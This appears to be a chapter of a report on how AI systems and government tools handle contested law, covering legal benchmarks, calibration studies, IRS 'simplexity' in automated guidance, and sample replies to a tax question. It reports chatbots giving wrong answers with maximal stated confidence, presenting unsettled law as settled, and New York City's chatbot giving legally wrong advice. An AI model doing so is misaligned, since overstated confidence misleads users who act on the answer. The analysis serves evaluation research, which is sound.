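Elangovan and colleagues warn that scoring against the spread of answers does not solve every problem. A model that knows nothing and always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on the six-to-four question, only 0.01 worse than a perfect answer. On a question that every expert answers the same way, it scores 0.25 worse than a perfect answer. A benchmark therefore also needs questions on which experts agree, or it cannot distinguish knowledge of a dispute from ignorance. It also needs a fairly large panel, because six votes out of ten are compatible with a true share of about 31 to 83 percent among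 all such experts.

### Votes and arguments

A lawyer could object that the number of people who hold a view is a poor measure of the strength of the argument for it. Judge Graves was outvoted in *K Alain*, and Dworkin would say that Graves might still have been right. The result also depends on who is on the panel. Ten lawyers who represent hedge funds might favour exemption nine to one, while ten former government lawyers might split the other way.

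The score is meant to show only whether a model's answer reflects how far experts disagree. The objection would be decisive if the score were meant to show which reading is correct. Users need to know the extent of the disagreement whichever side has the better argument, and a count measures it directly. Someone who has read the argument needs to grade its quality separately.

Asking experts only which answer they prefer can make a contested question look settled. Nine of ten tax lawyers might read a provision as granting an exemption, while all ten think a competent colleague could defend the opposite reading. The panel should therefore be asked both which reading they prefer and which readings a competent lawyer could defend. The second question also helps exclude frivolous theories, since one expert's vote is not enough to make a theory defensible.

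### Rubrics and unsettled law

Long answers need a different method, because a probability doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. Many benchmarks now use a rubric, a list of specific points that a grader checks one by one. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 413 questions on American law, written and reviewed by 15 practising attorneys. Each question has a reference answer, a list of sources and about nine rubric items on average. The AI systems can search the web and a database of court opinions before they reply.

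In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a reply passes only if it satisfies every item and its citations check out. A system with a 95 percent chance of satisfying each of nine items independently would satisfy all nine only 63 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, earned 85.4 percent of the available points but passed only 42.9 percent of the questions. By November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard with 55.77 percent on the 208 questions reserved for testing.

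Because another model, GPT-5.4, does the grading, Drozdov and colleagues compared it with three attorneys on 341 rubric items. The attorneys matched their own majority on 83.4 percent of items, and GPT-5.4 matched it on 87.4 percent. But a note in the paper describes the attorneys' figure as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If that is right, each attorney matched the majority about 92 percent of the time on average, more often than GPT-5.4 did. The attorneys split on about half the items if the first description is right, and on about a quarter if the note is. Either is a lot of disagreement about whether a reply contains a specific point, especially since the attorneys kept only questions with answers objective enough for them to agree on.

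That condition excludes many contested questions, but some questions about disputes still meet it. Lawyers disagree about whether the analyst is exempt, but they can agree on whether the appeals courts are divided over the exemption. The benchmark has 27 questions about agreement or disagreement among courts, and the 13 models passed an average of 17.9 percent of them. They passed 20.4 percent of the broader group of questions that involve reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9 percent of the rest. Longer rubrics do not explain the gap. Every model on the live leaderboard also does worse on these questions.

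The results suggest that models struggle to describe conflicting law even when asked about it. They do not show whether a model would mention a conflict unprompted. The benchmark has no separate score for flagging unsettled law, and Drozdov and colleagues leave measuring when systems "appropriately surface uncertainty" to future work. Only five of the 413 questions are public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether individual rubric items reward flagging unsettled law. Because all the items carry positive points, a reply that wrongly calls a settled rule disputed loses marks only if the mistake makes it miss a required item.

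Other professional benchmarks come close to testing whether answers flag expert disagreement, but don't quite do it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 rubric criteria each worth between −10 and +10 points. For law, its "Handling Uncertainty" category covers incomplete or ambiguous facts, which call for asking the user a question rather than reporting a dispute. Individual criteria may still reward a flag, and since the tasks are public, somebody could count how many do. *PLawBench* (2026) sorts its criteria into six groups, from identifying the issues to professional ethics, and none is specifically about unsettled law. In medicine, AcuityBench separates out its disputed cases, but it scores judgements of urgency rather than accounts of the disagreement.

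### When the right authority is missing

Some tests give credit for declining to answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, adapted a set of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick which of five options states what that case held. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies.

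The six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in many of these passages, from 38 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Most were small, cheap models, and Demir set them to reason as little as possible, so stronger models might do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of these, Jev wrongly picked a holding least often, 30 percent of the time, but it also declined to answer 26 percent of the passages that did have a correct holding.

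Two of the decision models show why accuracy is a poor summary. Over all the passages, they were almost equally accurate, with pplx-decider right 73.1 percent of the time and d1-ultra 73.6 percent. But when no holding was correct, pplx-decider picked one anyway in 56.5 percent of those passages, compared with 41.0 percent for d1-ultra. A lawyer who fears citing the wrong case would care much more about the second comparison.

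Demir therefore gives each system a penalty of k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than sending a lawyer to check an answer that was available. Gemini alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 passages. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the figures were 9.4 and 12.7. If k is 1, the penalties are nearly equal, at 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 for the pair, but if k is 5, they are 95.0 and 59.7. Nobody has measured k, which presumably differs between a student's essay and an appeal.

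An assistant that responds well when there is no authority may still respond badly when authorities conflict. In Demir's test, the right response to a missing holding is to cite nothing. But if the analyst asks about the exemption, citing nothing would hide the decisions on both sides. A model could score perfectly on the test and still wrongly tell the analyst that no authority addresses the question.

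The Boston example involves both problems, so a good reply has to report that the First Circuit has not ruled and then describe how other courts disagree. Demir acknowledges that the test covers only one kind of absence, and that a case may also be unusable because a court overruled it or it comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

### Confident errors in Indian contract law

A wrong answer does more harm if it sounds certain. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, a statutory source and its confidence from 1 to 10. The high-confidence error rate is the share of each chatbot's 60 answers that were wrong and had a confidence of at least 9.

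| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |

The rate combines how often a chatbot is wrong with how confident it is when wrong. ChatGPT's rate is low mostly because it made few errors, but it was still highly confident in more than half of them. Meta AI reported a confidence of 9 or 10 for every one of its errors, so its stated confidence gave users no warning. A chatbot could also get a rate of zero, however often it was wrong, by always reporting a confidence of 8.

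One of the 60 problems tested whether the chatbots would report that the law was unsettled. In 2018 India amended its Specific Relief Act to limit judges' discretion to refuse specific performance, an order that makes someone carry out a contract. It was unclear whether the change applied to existing contracts. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. The rubric required replies to recognise the current position and penalised them for presenting the 2022 ruling as current law without qualification. Meta AI treated the matter as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

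The instructions undermine this result. They told each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and to "provide a definitive verdict", while the rubric penalised certainty. A chatbot could have given a verdict and added a warning, but one that left out the warning was partly following its instructions. John and colleagues concede that the prompt may have raised the confidence scores. The problem also mixes two mistakes. A chatbot that misses the recall is relying on outdated law, like an adviser who still cites the Fifth Circuit's January opinion. One whose answer reflects the recall but omits the remaining doubt has failed to flag a dispute. A better test would phrase the question as a client would, without demanding a verdict, and score the two mistakes separately.

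### Overconfidence on hard questions

Other studies suggest that models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, which were 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate overall. One task varied only the difficulty. Models were given a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which that person died, and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2 percent confident on average, but their true chance of being right was 9.6 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5 percent confident and their true chance was 92.0 percent.

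People are also too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. This is partly a statistical effect that appears whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely. On this task, the confidence of models that reasoned before answering was off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the others.

Newer models are still overconfident. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Across the 87 that the researchers counted, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The method probably exaggerates the gap, because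 a model that picks problems by its own high estimates will pick many that it has overestimated. The estimates were still informative, since it resolved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave a chance of 80 to 89 percent, but only about 5 percent of those to which it gave less than 60.

The pattern also appears in a task closer to law. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception defeats them, as many legal rules do. Gemma-4-31B's Brier score was near zero on easy problems, whether the chain of rules was short or long, but rose to 0.201 on hard problems with long chains.

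How a researcher asks about confidence affects the size of the gap but perhaps not its direction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) estimated models' expected success from how much effort they predicted a task would take. For all 12 models, these estimates were higher relative to actual accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. GPT's were 1.5 percentage points too high on standard tasks and 25.7 points too high on hard ones, while Claude's were slightly too low on both. A model may also fail to identify a question as hard. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models could identify the hardest problems on a graduate economics exam, but their difficulty ratings for the other problems were barely related to how well they did.

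A hard question is not necessarily contested. The mathematical conjectures, for example, have answers that every expert would accept once someone found a proof. None of these studies measured confidence on contested questions, but they do give a good reason not to substitute a model's confidence for a flag, because that confidence is least reliable on the kind of question that most needs a flag.

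### A score for flags and fair accounts

A benchmark for contested questions could give separate credit for each part of a good answer. Before any grading, a panel of experts would divide an ideal answer into claims and mark each as settled or contested for a particular place and date. For each contested claim, they would list the defensible readings. Graders would then record four figures:

- S, the share of settled claims that the reply states correctly and does not call disputed
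- F, the share of contested claims that it flags as contested
- R, the share of the listed readings that it states fairly
- X, the share of settled claims that it wrongly flags as contested

The score is S + F + R − X, with a maximum of 3. Suppose the panel lists two settled claims for the Boston analyst: partners normally owe the tax on their profit share, and the exception does not cover guaranteed payments for services. The panel also lists one contested claim, that the analyst is exempt, along with the passive-investor and management readings.

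| Reply | S | F | R | X | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States both settled rules, then says flatly that the analyst is exempt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that experts disagree about all of it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both rules and the dispute, but explains only the management reading | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| States both rules, the dispute and both readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

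On a benchmark with equal numbers of settled and contested claims, a blanket warning earns nothing, because the penalties for its false flags cancel the points for its correct ones. The rule also discourages flags without explanations. A false flag lowers the score by two points, because the model loses the point for the settled claim and takes a one-point penalty. A correct flag adds one point, or two if the model also gives a fair account of the readings. A model that can explain both sides should therefore flag a claim when it thinks a dispute is more likely than not, but a model that can only say "experts disagree" should wait until it is at least two-thirds sure.

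Designers could change the penalty for false flags, much as Demir varies k. They should also publish the four figures separately, because a model that states the law well but never flags a dispute needs different training from one that flags everything. For each reading, a lawyer who favours it could judge fairness by checking whether the reply describes the reading as its supporters would and cites their best authority. If the panel cannot agree on whether a claim is settled, graders could leave that claim out of F and X and use the Brier score to compare the model's estimate with the panel's split.

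The panel would have to update its work whenever the law changed. If the First Circuit adopted the management reading and exempted analysts like this one, the exemption would become a settled claim in Boston, and a reply that still called it disputed would lose points for wrongly flagging a dispute.

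## Official guidance that presents disputed law as clear

Much official advice would score badly on a benchmark that gives credit for flagging disputes. Government agencies often explain unsettled law to the public in short, unqualified sentences, as do the automated tools on their websites. For example, a fund manager who read the IRS's partnership instructions in 2017 would have found a clear rule that limited liability was enough to make someone a limited partner. The agency began its campaign against working limited partners a year later.

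*Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017), an article by two tax law professors, gave this practice its name. Simplexity means that a government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to make it simpler. An example is a government web page that leaves out half the exceptions to a tax rule when those exceptions have not been repealed and still apply to people who have read only the page.

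### Three forms of simplexity

In *Simplexity*, a summary of the research for the University of Miami, Osofsky (2016) describes three ways IRS publications simplify the law. They present contested law as a clear rule, add the agency's own gloss, or leave out exceptions and other details.

The IRS stated contested law as a clear rule in 2020, after some pandemic relief payments went to people who had died. It posted a flat "No" to the question of whether someone who had died qualified, and told families to return the money. Blank and Osofsky report in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* that several tax practitioners read the statute as allowing the payments, because it covered people who had been eligible in 2018 or 2019. IRS managers had at first thought so too, and the agency's 2020 answer was the opposite of the position it had taken on the same statutory wording in 2008.

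An official explanation of the law can add a test that the law doesn't contain. Businesses can usually deduct repairs at once, but not improvements to their property, and the IRS said in one publication that improvements are "generally major expenditures". Osofsky imagines a pizza shop owner who spends $6,000 on plumbing after a flood, twice the usual annual cost. The owner might well conclude from the publication that the cost is not deductible. But the regulations contain no "major expenditure" test, and some of their examples suggest that the owner may be able to deduct it.

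The Interactive Tax Assistant, a question-and-answer tool on the IRS website, lists artificial teeth as a deductible medical expense but omits the exception for purely cosmetic treatment. An aspiring model who gets artificial teeth only to look better would therefore receive the wrong answer.

### What the automated tools answered

*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025), a chapter of their book *Automated Agencies*, covers research from 2019 to 2023 into the automated legal guidance of every US federal agency. The research concentrated on two tools, and an earlier article, also titled *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), explains how each works. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions, follows a decision tree and ends on a screen headed "Answers". It had 55 topics in January 2021 and received more than five million visits in 2020.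 Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, interprets a typed question and selects a prewritten reply.

The researchers asked both tools questions on behalf of imaginary users and compared the replies with statutes, regulations and court decisions. They also interviewed officials who ran such tools, but not the people who used them. The table shows six questions for the Interactive Tax Assistant. Cauble (2025) discusses the last three in *Exceptional Cases*, a review of the book.

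| Question | Tool's answer | Position in law | Effect of following the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is my tax return due? (asked in April 2020) | July 15 | The same | None |
| Must a childless couple with $30,000 of income file a return for 2020? | Yes | The same | None |
| Can a building contractor deduct the cost of a business degree (MBA)? | Yes | Courts have decided similar cases both ways | May pay too little tax |
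| Are artificial teeth deductible? (asked by the model) | Yes | Not if purely cosmetic | Pays too little tax |
| Is a college swimmer's athletic scholarship taxable? | Yes | Possibly not | May pay too much tax |
| Can a chronically ill person deduct the cost of a home health aide? | No | Sometimes | May pay too much tax |

A decision tree can hide a dispute in one of its questions, as the contractor's case shows. One question in the tool is whether the expense relates to a business "already established" when the studies began. The contractor already builds houses and answers yes, but wants the degree to market the firm and oversee teams of builders. A court might ask whether that is the same business. The tool has no follow-up question about this, and the result it gives is that the expenses are deductible.

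A tool for the fund manager could fail in the same way. It might ask "Are you a limited partner?", accept a yes and report that the profit share is exempt. The manager would have answered the question that divided the judges in *K Alain* without knowing it was a legal question.

In another version of the book's example, the student works for a large company. The tool again starts by suggesting that the student can take a deduction, then mentions near the end that employees can no longer deduct education expenses. Cauble points out that this last statement overrides everything before it.

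Emma's replies can mislead by being too narrow. A permanent resident who asked about leaving the United States for eight months was told that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. This is accurate, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. To find that warning, a user had to follow Emma's link to related information and read a further page. An immigration lawyer would probably have asked whether the client hoped to become a citizen.

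These examples are good evidence of how the tools go wrong, but not of how often. Blank and Osofsky chose them to illustrate types of error, and found that the Interactive Tax Assistant often answered simple questions accurately, such as those about deadlines and forms.

### Who bears the cost

People who follow an answer that is too strict may never learn that they had an argument against it. Within six months of the IRS's statement about payments to the dead, families had returned nearly 60,000 payments worth more than $72 million. Some may have been responding to the Treasury secretary's public demand for the money, so the web page may not account for all the repayments. A swimmer who pays tax on the scholarship may discover the mistake only after the deadline for amending the return, and Cauble notes that having trusted the tool does not extend that deadline.

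If the tool's answer is too generous, the IRS can still audit the contractor and reject the deduction that its own tool approved, because courts treat statutes, regulations and judicial decisions as the law and informal guidance only as explanation. The tool's answer is also not on the list of authorities that can supply a reasonable basis, one of the standards that protect against penalties. The contractor could still claim to have acted with reasonable cause and in good faith, but would need a record of the tool's questions and answers, which few people save.

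A tax lawyer could do much more for the same contractor. Blank and Osofsky suggest that the lawyer might study the ten examples in the regulations, advise the contractor to start mass marketing before applying for the degree, and write an opinion that would help defend against penalties. Taxpayers with more at stake can pay the IRS for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction. They must disclose all relevant facts, but can then generally rely on the ruling.

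At average fees of $200 to $400 an hour, legal advice can easily cost more than the tax at issue. Nobody records who consults a tax lawyer, but Blank and Osofsky infer from these fees that mostly wealthier people get access to the legal arguments. That inference is reasonable, though there are exceptions. In 2020, a public interest group and a law firm working for free persuaded a court that prisoners were entitled to relief payments, contrary to the IRS's website.

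Even clients who pay an ordinary tax preparer may receive the IRS's simplified version of the law. Cauble asked 143 professional preparers which sources they would consult on a hypothetical client's question. Without prompting, 59 percent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website, though most of them also consult other sources.

### The case for simple answers

Agencies have good reasons to simplify. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires them to communicate clearly with the public, and few shop owners could use a regulation that tells them to "capitalize the related amounts" paid to improve a "unit of property". In *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity*, a response to the original article, Zelenak (2017) agrees that some simplexity is inevitable when the IRS explains such law to the general public.

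Automated tools can also be more consistent than people. The IRS built an internal version of the Interactive Tax Assistant in 2008 because staff who consulted printed publications had given callers conflicting answers. It concluded that the tool made replies faster and more accurate. Human help is still unreliable. In 2025, inspectors made 91 unannounced visits to the IRS's walk-in centres and did not get full assistance on 30 of them (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). The IRS also lost about a quarter of its workforce between January and May 2025, so it cannot advise everyone individually.

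Officials told Blank and Osofsky that they try to choose topics the tool can handle without long legal analysis. The law may therefore be settled on most users' questions, although the study did not count how many. Someone who asks for a filing deadline does not need an explanation of statutory interpretation.

This argument strongly supports short answers to settled questions, but it does not justify hiding disputes from the minority of users they affect. Osofsky suggests that the IRS could "red-flag" its simplifications, so the explanation stays readable and people with unusual facts know to look further. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could check whether the IRS had marked the right passages.

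Officials may not notice which answers need a flag. Many told Blank and Osofsky that their tools were effective because the answers matched the agency's own summaries of the law. Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, another review of the book, that the tools mostly deliver pieces of existing publications, so an official who trusts a publication will also trust the pieces taken from it. But comparing the tool with the publication won't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

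### Should an agency have to stand by its answers?

Blank and Osofsky propose that people should be able to hold agencies to some automated answers. They distinguish unilateral guidance, which is the same for every user, from bilateral guidance, which depends on what the user enters. Unilateral guidance would bind the agency if the user reasonably relied on it. Users could cite either kind in their defence against penalties.

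Cauble doubts that the distinction fits the Interactive Tax Assistant. The IRS writes every question and every possible reply, so it can foresee each result much as it can check a publication. If anything, trusting the tool is more reasonable because its answers seem personal. Even so, Cauble thinks the law probably cannot let people pay less tax than they owe because an official answer was wrong. According to Cauble, Zelenak raises the same difficulty in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*.

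Zelenak also suspects that most people think about tax only when they file a return. By then the contractor has already paid for the degree, and without the deduction he or she simply pays the tax that was due all along. Cauble replies that some people check before they spend, and that even a late correction can hurt someone who has made other commitments and cannot easily find the money.

Relief from penalties avoids the main objection, because the taxpayer would still pay the correct tax. Taxpayers could still act in bad faith, however. The aspiring model might suspect that the answer about artificial teeth was not meant for cosmetic work and claim the deduction anyway. Cauble notes that courts already judge good faith in other penalty cases.

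Warnings alone may not work as well as intended. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by reflecting users' remarks back to them. People insisted that it understood them even after he explained how it worked. Lawsky fears that users of official tools will similarly believe they have received personal advice when they have not, despite "abundant disclosures".

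### Recommendation 2022-3

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that advises other agencies on procedure, commissioned part of Blank and Osofsky's study. In June 2022 it adopted Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*. In paragraph 11, which covers disputed law most directly, ACUS recommends that agencies be open about the limits of automated advice when the law is "unclear or unsettled" or its application depends heavily on the facts. It also recommends that automated tools give users access, where practicable, to the statutes, rules and decisions behind their answers.

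Paragraphs 18 to 20 deal with reliance. Agencies should let users obtain a dated written record of the exchange. Agencies should also consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should be a defence against penalties, and announce their position prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's explanations should say so prominently, including on the written record.

A reply to the contractor that followed paragraphs 11 and 20 might read:

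> You may be able to deduct this cost. Courts have allowed some people to deduct the cost of an MBA and refused others, depending partly on the work they were already doing. The IRS may disagree with your claim and is not bound by this answer.

The provisions on reliance are weaker than those on disclosure. An agency that considered a penalty defence, rejected it and published a clear disclaimer could comply fully with paragraphs 19 and 20 and still leave the user with all the risk. Blank and Osofsky's 2023 article goes further, saying that agencies should accept reasonable reliance as a defence.

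### Whether agencies follow it

The evidence on compliance is patchy and mostly concerns the IRS. Cauble tested the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant for tax year 2024 with a hypothetical stroke patient, Oliver, who has breathing difficulties. He leaves a city full of wildfire smoke on a doctor's strong recommendation but sees no doctor while away. Existing cases leave it uncertain whether he can deduct the trip as a medical expense. To use the tool, Oliver has to say whether the trip was primarily for "receiving qualified medical care". If he answers no, the tool reports that the expenses are not deductible and omits the uncertainty, which it should disclose under paragraph 11.

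An IRS publication on the same subject also sounds definite, and it seems to have had a stronger effect. In Cauble's survey of people without tax expertise, 77 percent of the 176 who read an excerpt from the publication concluded that a taxpayer like Oliver could not deduct the trip, compared with 53 percent of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. The publication warns that a trip for general health does not count even on a doctor's advice, which people who answer no in the tool never see. More detail therefore made people more likely to reject an arguable deduction, and adding text helps only if it tells readers that the point is unsettled.

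Under paragraph 13, agencies should also show when they last updated a tool and keep a public archive that explains the changes. Lawsky reports that users cannot find out when the text behind the automated tools changed, although the IRS dates its publications and keeps old ones online. The opening page of a tax topic may carry a date, but that date does not show whether a particular answer has changed. Under paragraph 14, agencies should publish the tools' questions and responses. In 2025, reviewers were still discussing a proposal to release the decision trees. Lawsky wants agencies to publish the computer code too.

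In March 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested a different IRS chatbot, which helps people who owe tax or have not filed a return. TIGTA's report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, was published in June 2026. Auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, some because of broken links and others because they gave too little detail. They also typed 53 terms into its search box, and for 44 of them the chatbot either did not recognise the term or answered inadequately. It sometimes returned computer code.

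These figures show that the tool was poorly maintained, but not whether it oversimplified disputed law. The auditors mainly reported whether it recognised questions and gave users enough information to act, so they could have accepted a clear but one-sided answer. The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has corrected the broken links and inadequate responses.

TIGTA's finding about feedback is more relevant to Recommendation 2022-3, which asks agencies to let users report errors. The collection chatbot asked people whether its information was helpful and thanked them for helping to improve the service, but gave them no space for comments. IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Even a well-run survey would probably miss simplexity, because users who don't know about an exception have no reason to complain.

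### Government assistants built on language models

The collection chatbot uses fixed topics and no generative AI. IRS officials told TIGTA that the agency had put its AI strategy on hold indefinitely while it waited for the Treasury's. Cauble explains that agencies have avoided generative AI for legal guidance because it might depart from the law in ways they could not predict.

New York City took that risk in 2023 with a chatbot that answered business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both answers were wrong under settled law, which is a more basic problem than simplexity. In January 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service published the results of its first trial of GOV.UK Chat, which uses official web pages to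 answer questions. Most users found it useful, but the agency concluded that its answers were not yet accurate enough for a government website.

A language model could still fix one weakness of the decision tree. It could ask the contractor to describe the business, then ask about details that might matter, such as the plan to manage builders. Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government "Slop"*, would give the technology to human IRS staff, who could use it to search the agency's long internal manual while they spoke to a taxpayer. Someone with training would then see the answer before the taxpayer acted on it. Wallace argues for this partly because teaching people to apply the tax rules takes so much work. By one estimate, training 100 new revenue agents in the small business division takes 18 experienced colleagues teaching full time for two years. Wallace admits the idea may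 be "wishful thinking", since it assumes a better-funded IRS.

Private assistants can spread an agency's simplifications even if the agency never adopts a language model. Blank and Osofsky found that the popular tax-preparation program TurboTax often repeats statements from IRS publications, including some that depart from the law. A chatbot that searches the web may do the same, since the IRS's plain-language pages are easy to find and quote. These pages are good evidence of the IRS's position but weaker evidence of the law. An assistant advising the pizza shop's owner should present the "major expenditure" test as the agency's description and check the examples in the regulations before saying whether the plumbing is deductible.

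## Ways to present competing readings

An assistant that has found a dispute still has to decide how much of it to include in the reply. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can go wrong when it includes none. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people usually decide what such a term means. The definition covers both ambiguous and vague words, so it applies to choosing between a limited partner's status and role, and to deciding what counts as a "significant" part in management. It excludes words with one clearly correct sense, such as "bank" in a question about mortgages.

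Lawyers and doctors also give people one reading and leave out the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the practice is more worrying in language models, partly because so many people ask the same few systems. Readers may also take a polished reply as final, where they might have thought over a person's opinion. And nobody can appeal a chatbot's reading of the tax code, whereas courts and guideline panels publish their reasons and can hear objections. The government could, for example, ask the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its January opinion.

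Some of the harms they list could easily follow from legal or medical advice. In "epistemic narrowing", the user loses sight of other possibilities. The analyst might never hear of the Tax Court's test, or a patient with unusual symptoms might get a standard diagnosis without learning how poorly it fits. In "normative smuggling", the model's values replace the user's while the reply looks neutral. An example is a reply that a therapy isn't worth the risk, given to a patient who would have accepted that risk. Two people can also receive different readings without knowing it. The analyst might leave the profit share out of self-employment income while the fund's accountant, after asking the same chatbot, reports it as taxable on Schedule K-1.

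Gur-Arieh et al. also object to rewriting ambiguous rules, which He et al. had done to reduce disagreement among models. Gur-Arieh et al. see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people could apply the rule differently, and they worry that agreement would make a choice between values look like the only correct answer. This objection is persuasive for a rule about "humanity's benefit", but less so for a tax exemption, where most people would welcome a clearer rule as long as Congress or the Treasury wrote it.

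The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often models reduce an ambiguity to one interpretation or how much damage follows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that models often have to select one interpretation to be useful, and they consider this a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe.

### Five answers to the analyst

Suppose the Boston analyst has told an assistant everything that matters. The fund's main office is in Boston, the analyst is a limited partner with limited liability, and the job is full time but involves no management. The analyst wants to know whether self-employment tax is due on the profit share. The shortest reply is one flat answer:

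> No, your profit share is exempt because you are a limited partner who does not manage the business. But you do owe the tax on guaranteed payments for your services.

The analyst would leave the profit share out of self-employment income. This format suits an investor who does no work for the fund and is exempt under every reading. But it leaves out the Tax Court's test, so the analyst wouldn't know there was a reason to consider disclosure or watch for a new ruling.

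A cautious developer might have the assistant add a general disclaimer:

> Your profit share is probably exempt because you are a limited partner who does not manage the business. Tax law can change, and this is general information, not tax advice.

The analyst would probably file the same return as before, because neither "probably" nor the disclaimer reveals that courts disagree.

The assistant could instead give a preferred reading and its strongest rival:

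> The better view is that your profit share is exempt, but this is not settled in Boston. The federal appeals courts for Texas and New York have left open the possibility that a limited partner can work without managing. The Tax Court's 2023 test goes against you because it exempts only passive investors. The First Circuit could choose between these views in *Denham Capital Management*, which was still pending in late October 2026. I suggest checking for a ruling before you file and, if there isn't one, asking a tax adviser whether to disclose your position.

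The analyst now has a provisional answer, the main reason it could be wrong, and something to check.

An assistant that cannot rank the readings could set them side by side, with the consequences of each:

> Courts have used two tests that give you different results, and as of late October 2026, the First Circuit, which covers Boston, had not chosen between them. Under one test, a limited partner may work without managing, so you owe no self-employment tax on your profit share. If you file on this basis and lose, you will owe the tax with interest, and possibly a penalty. Under the other, only passive investors are exempt, so you owe the tax. If you pay it and the courts later adopt the first test, you can claim a refund, normally within three years of filing.

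The analyst has to choose a filing position. Because the reply includes the consequences of each mistake, a cautious analyst can choose without deciding which court is right. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which test is stronger.

Finally, the assistant could refer the question to a professional:

> Whether you owe this tax depends on an unsettled point of law. Please consult a tax professional.

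The analyst would have to find and pay an adviser, or guess. Referral is sensible when someone faces an audit or a large bill, but the analyst can't tell from this reply whether the fee is worth paying. A better referral would name section 1402(a)(13) and suggest bringing the partnership agreement and Schedule K-1, along with a question to ask, such as whether the position has substantial authority.

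Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend showing interpretations side by side, with brief reasons and a note on where they differ. They also suggest a control that lets users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". This would suit people who already suspect a dispute, but anyone unaware of it would have no reason to use the control, so even a best guess should mention that the point is unsettled.

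### Whether to commit to one answer

People have to act even when experts disagree. The analyst has to file a return, and a patient has to start a treatment or wait. If an AI system only lists the possible readings, the user is left to judge which is stronger, which is the hardest task and the one they are least able to do. A client who has no tax lawyer to show the list to may pick whichever reading comes first or costs less.

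Not saying which answer is better may also not be neutral. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) considers people who tell a chatbot that they intend to do something potentially harmful. If the chatbot discusses the plan without judging it, the person may take the reply as approval. A manager who says they plan to leave the profit share off the return might take a balanced summary of the case law as approval too. The parallel is imperfect, because the paper is about personal conduct and a reader may expect a legal summary to be neutral.

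On the other hand, the user bears the consequences of a wrong answer. A user who doesn't know that the answer might be wrong has no reason to take precautions such as disclosing the position or claiming a refund. The assistant's choice of reading may also be close to arbitrary. GPT-4o split 12 to 8 on the Colorado free speech case, so a flat answer would have hidden that another call could easily have gone the other way. And a reading that suits one person's tolerance for risk may not suit another's.

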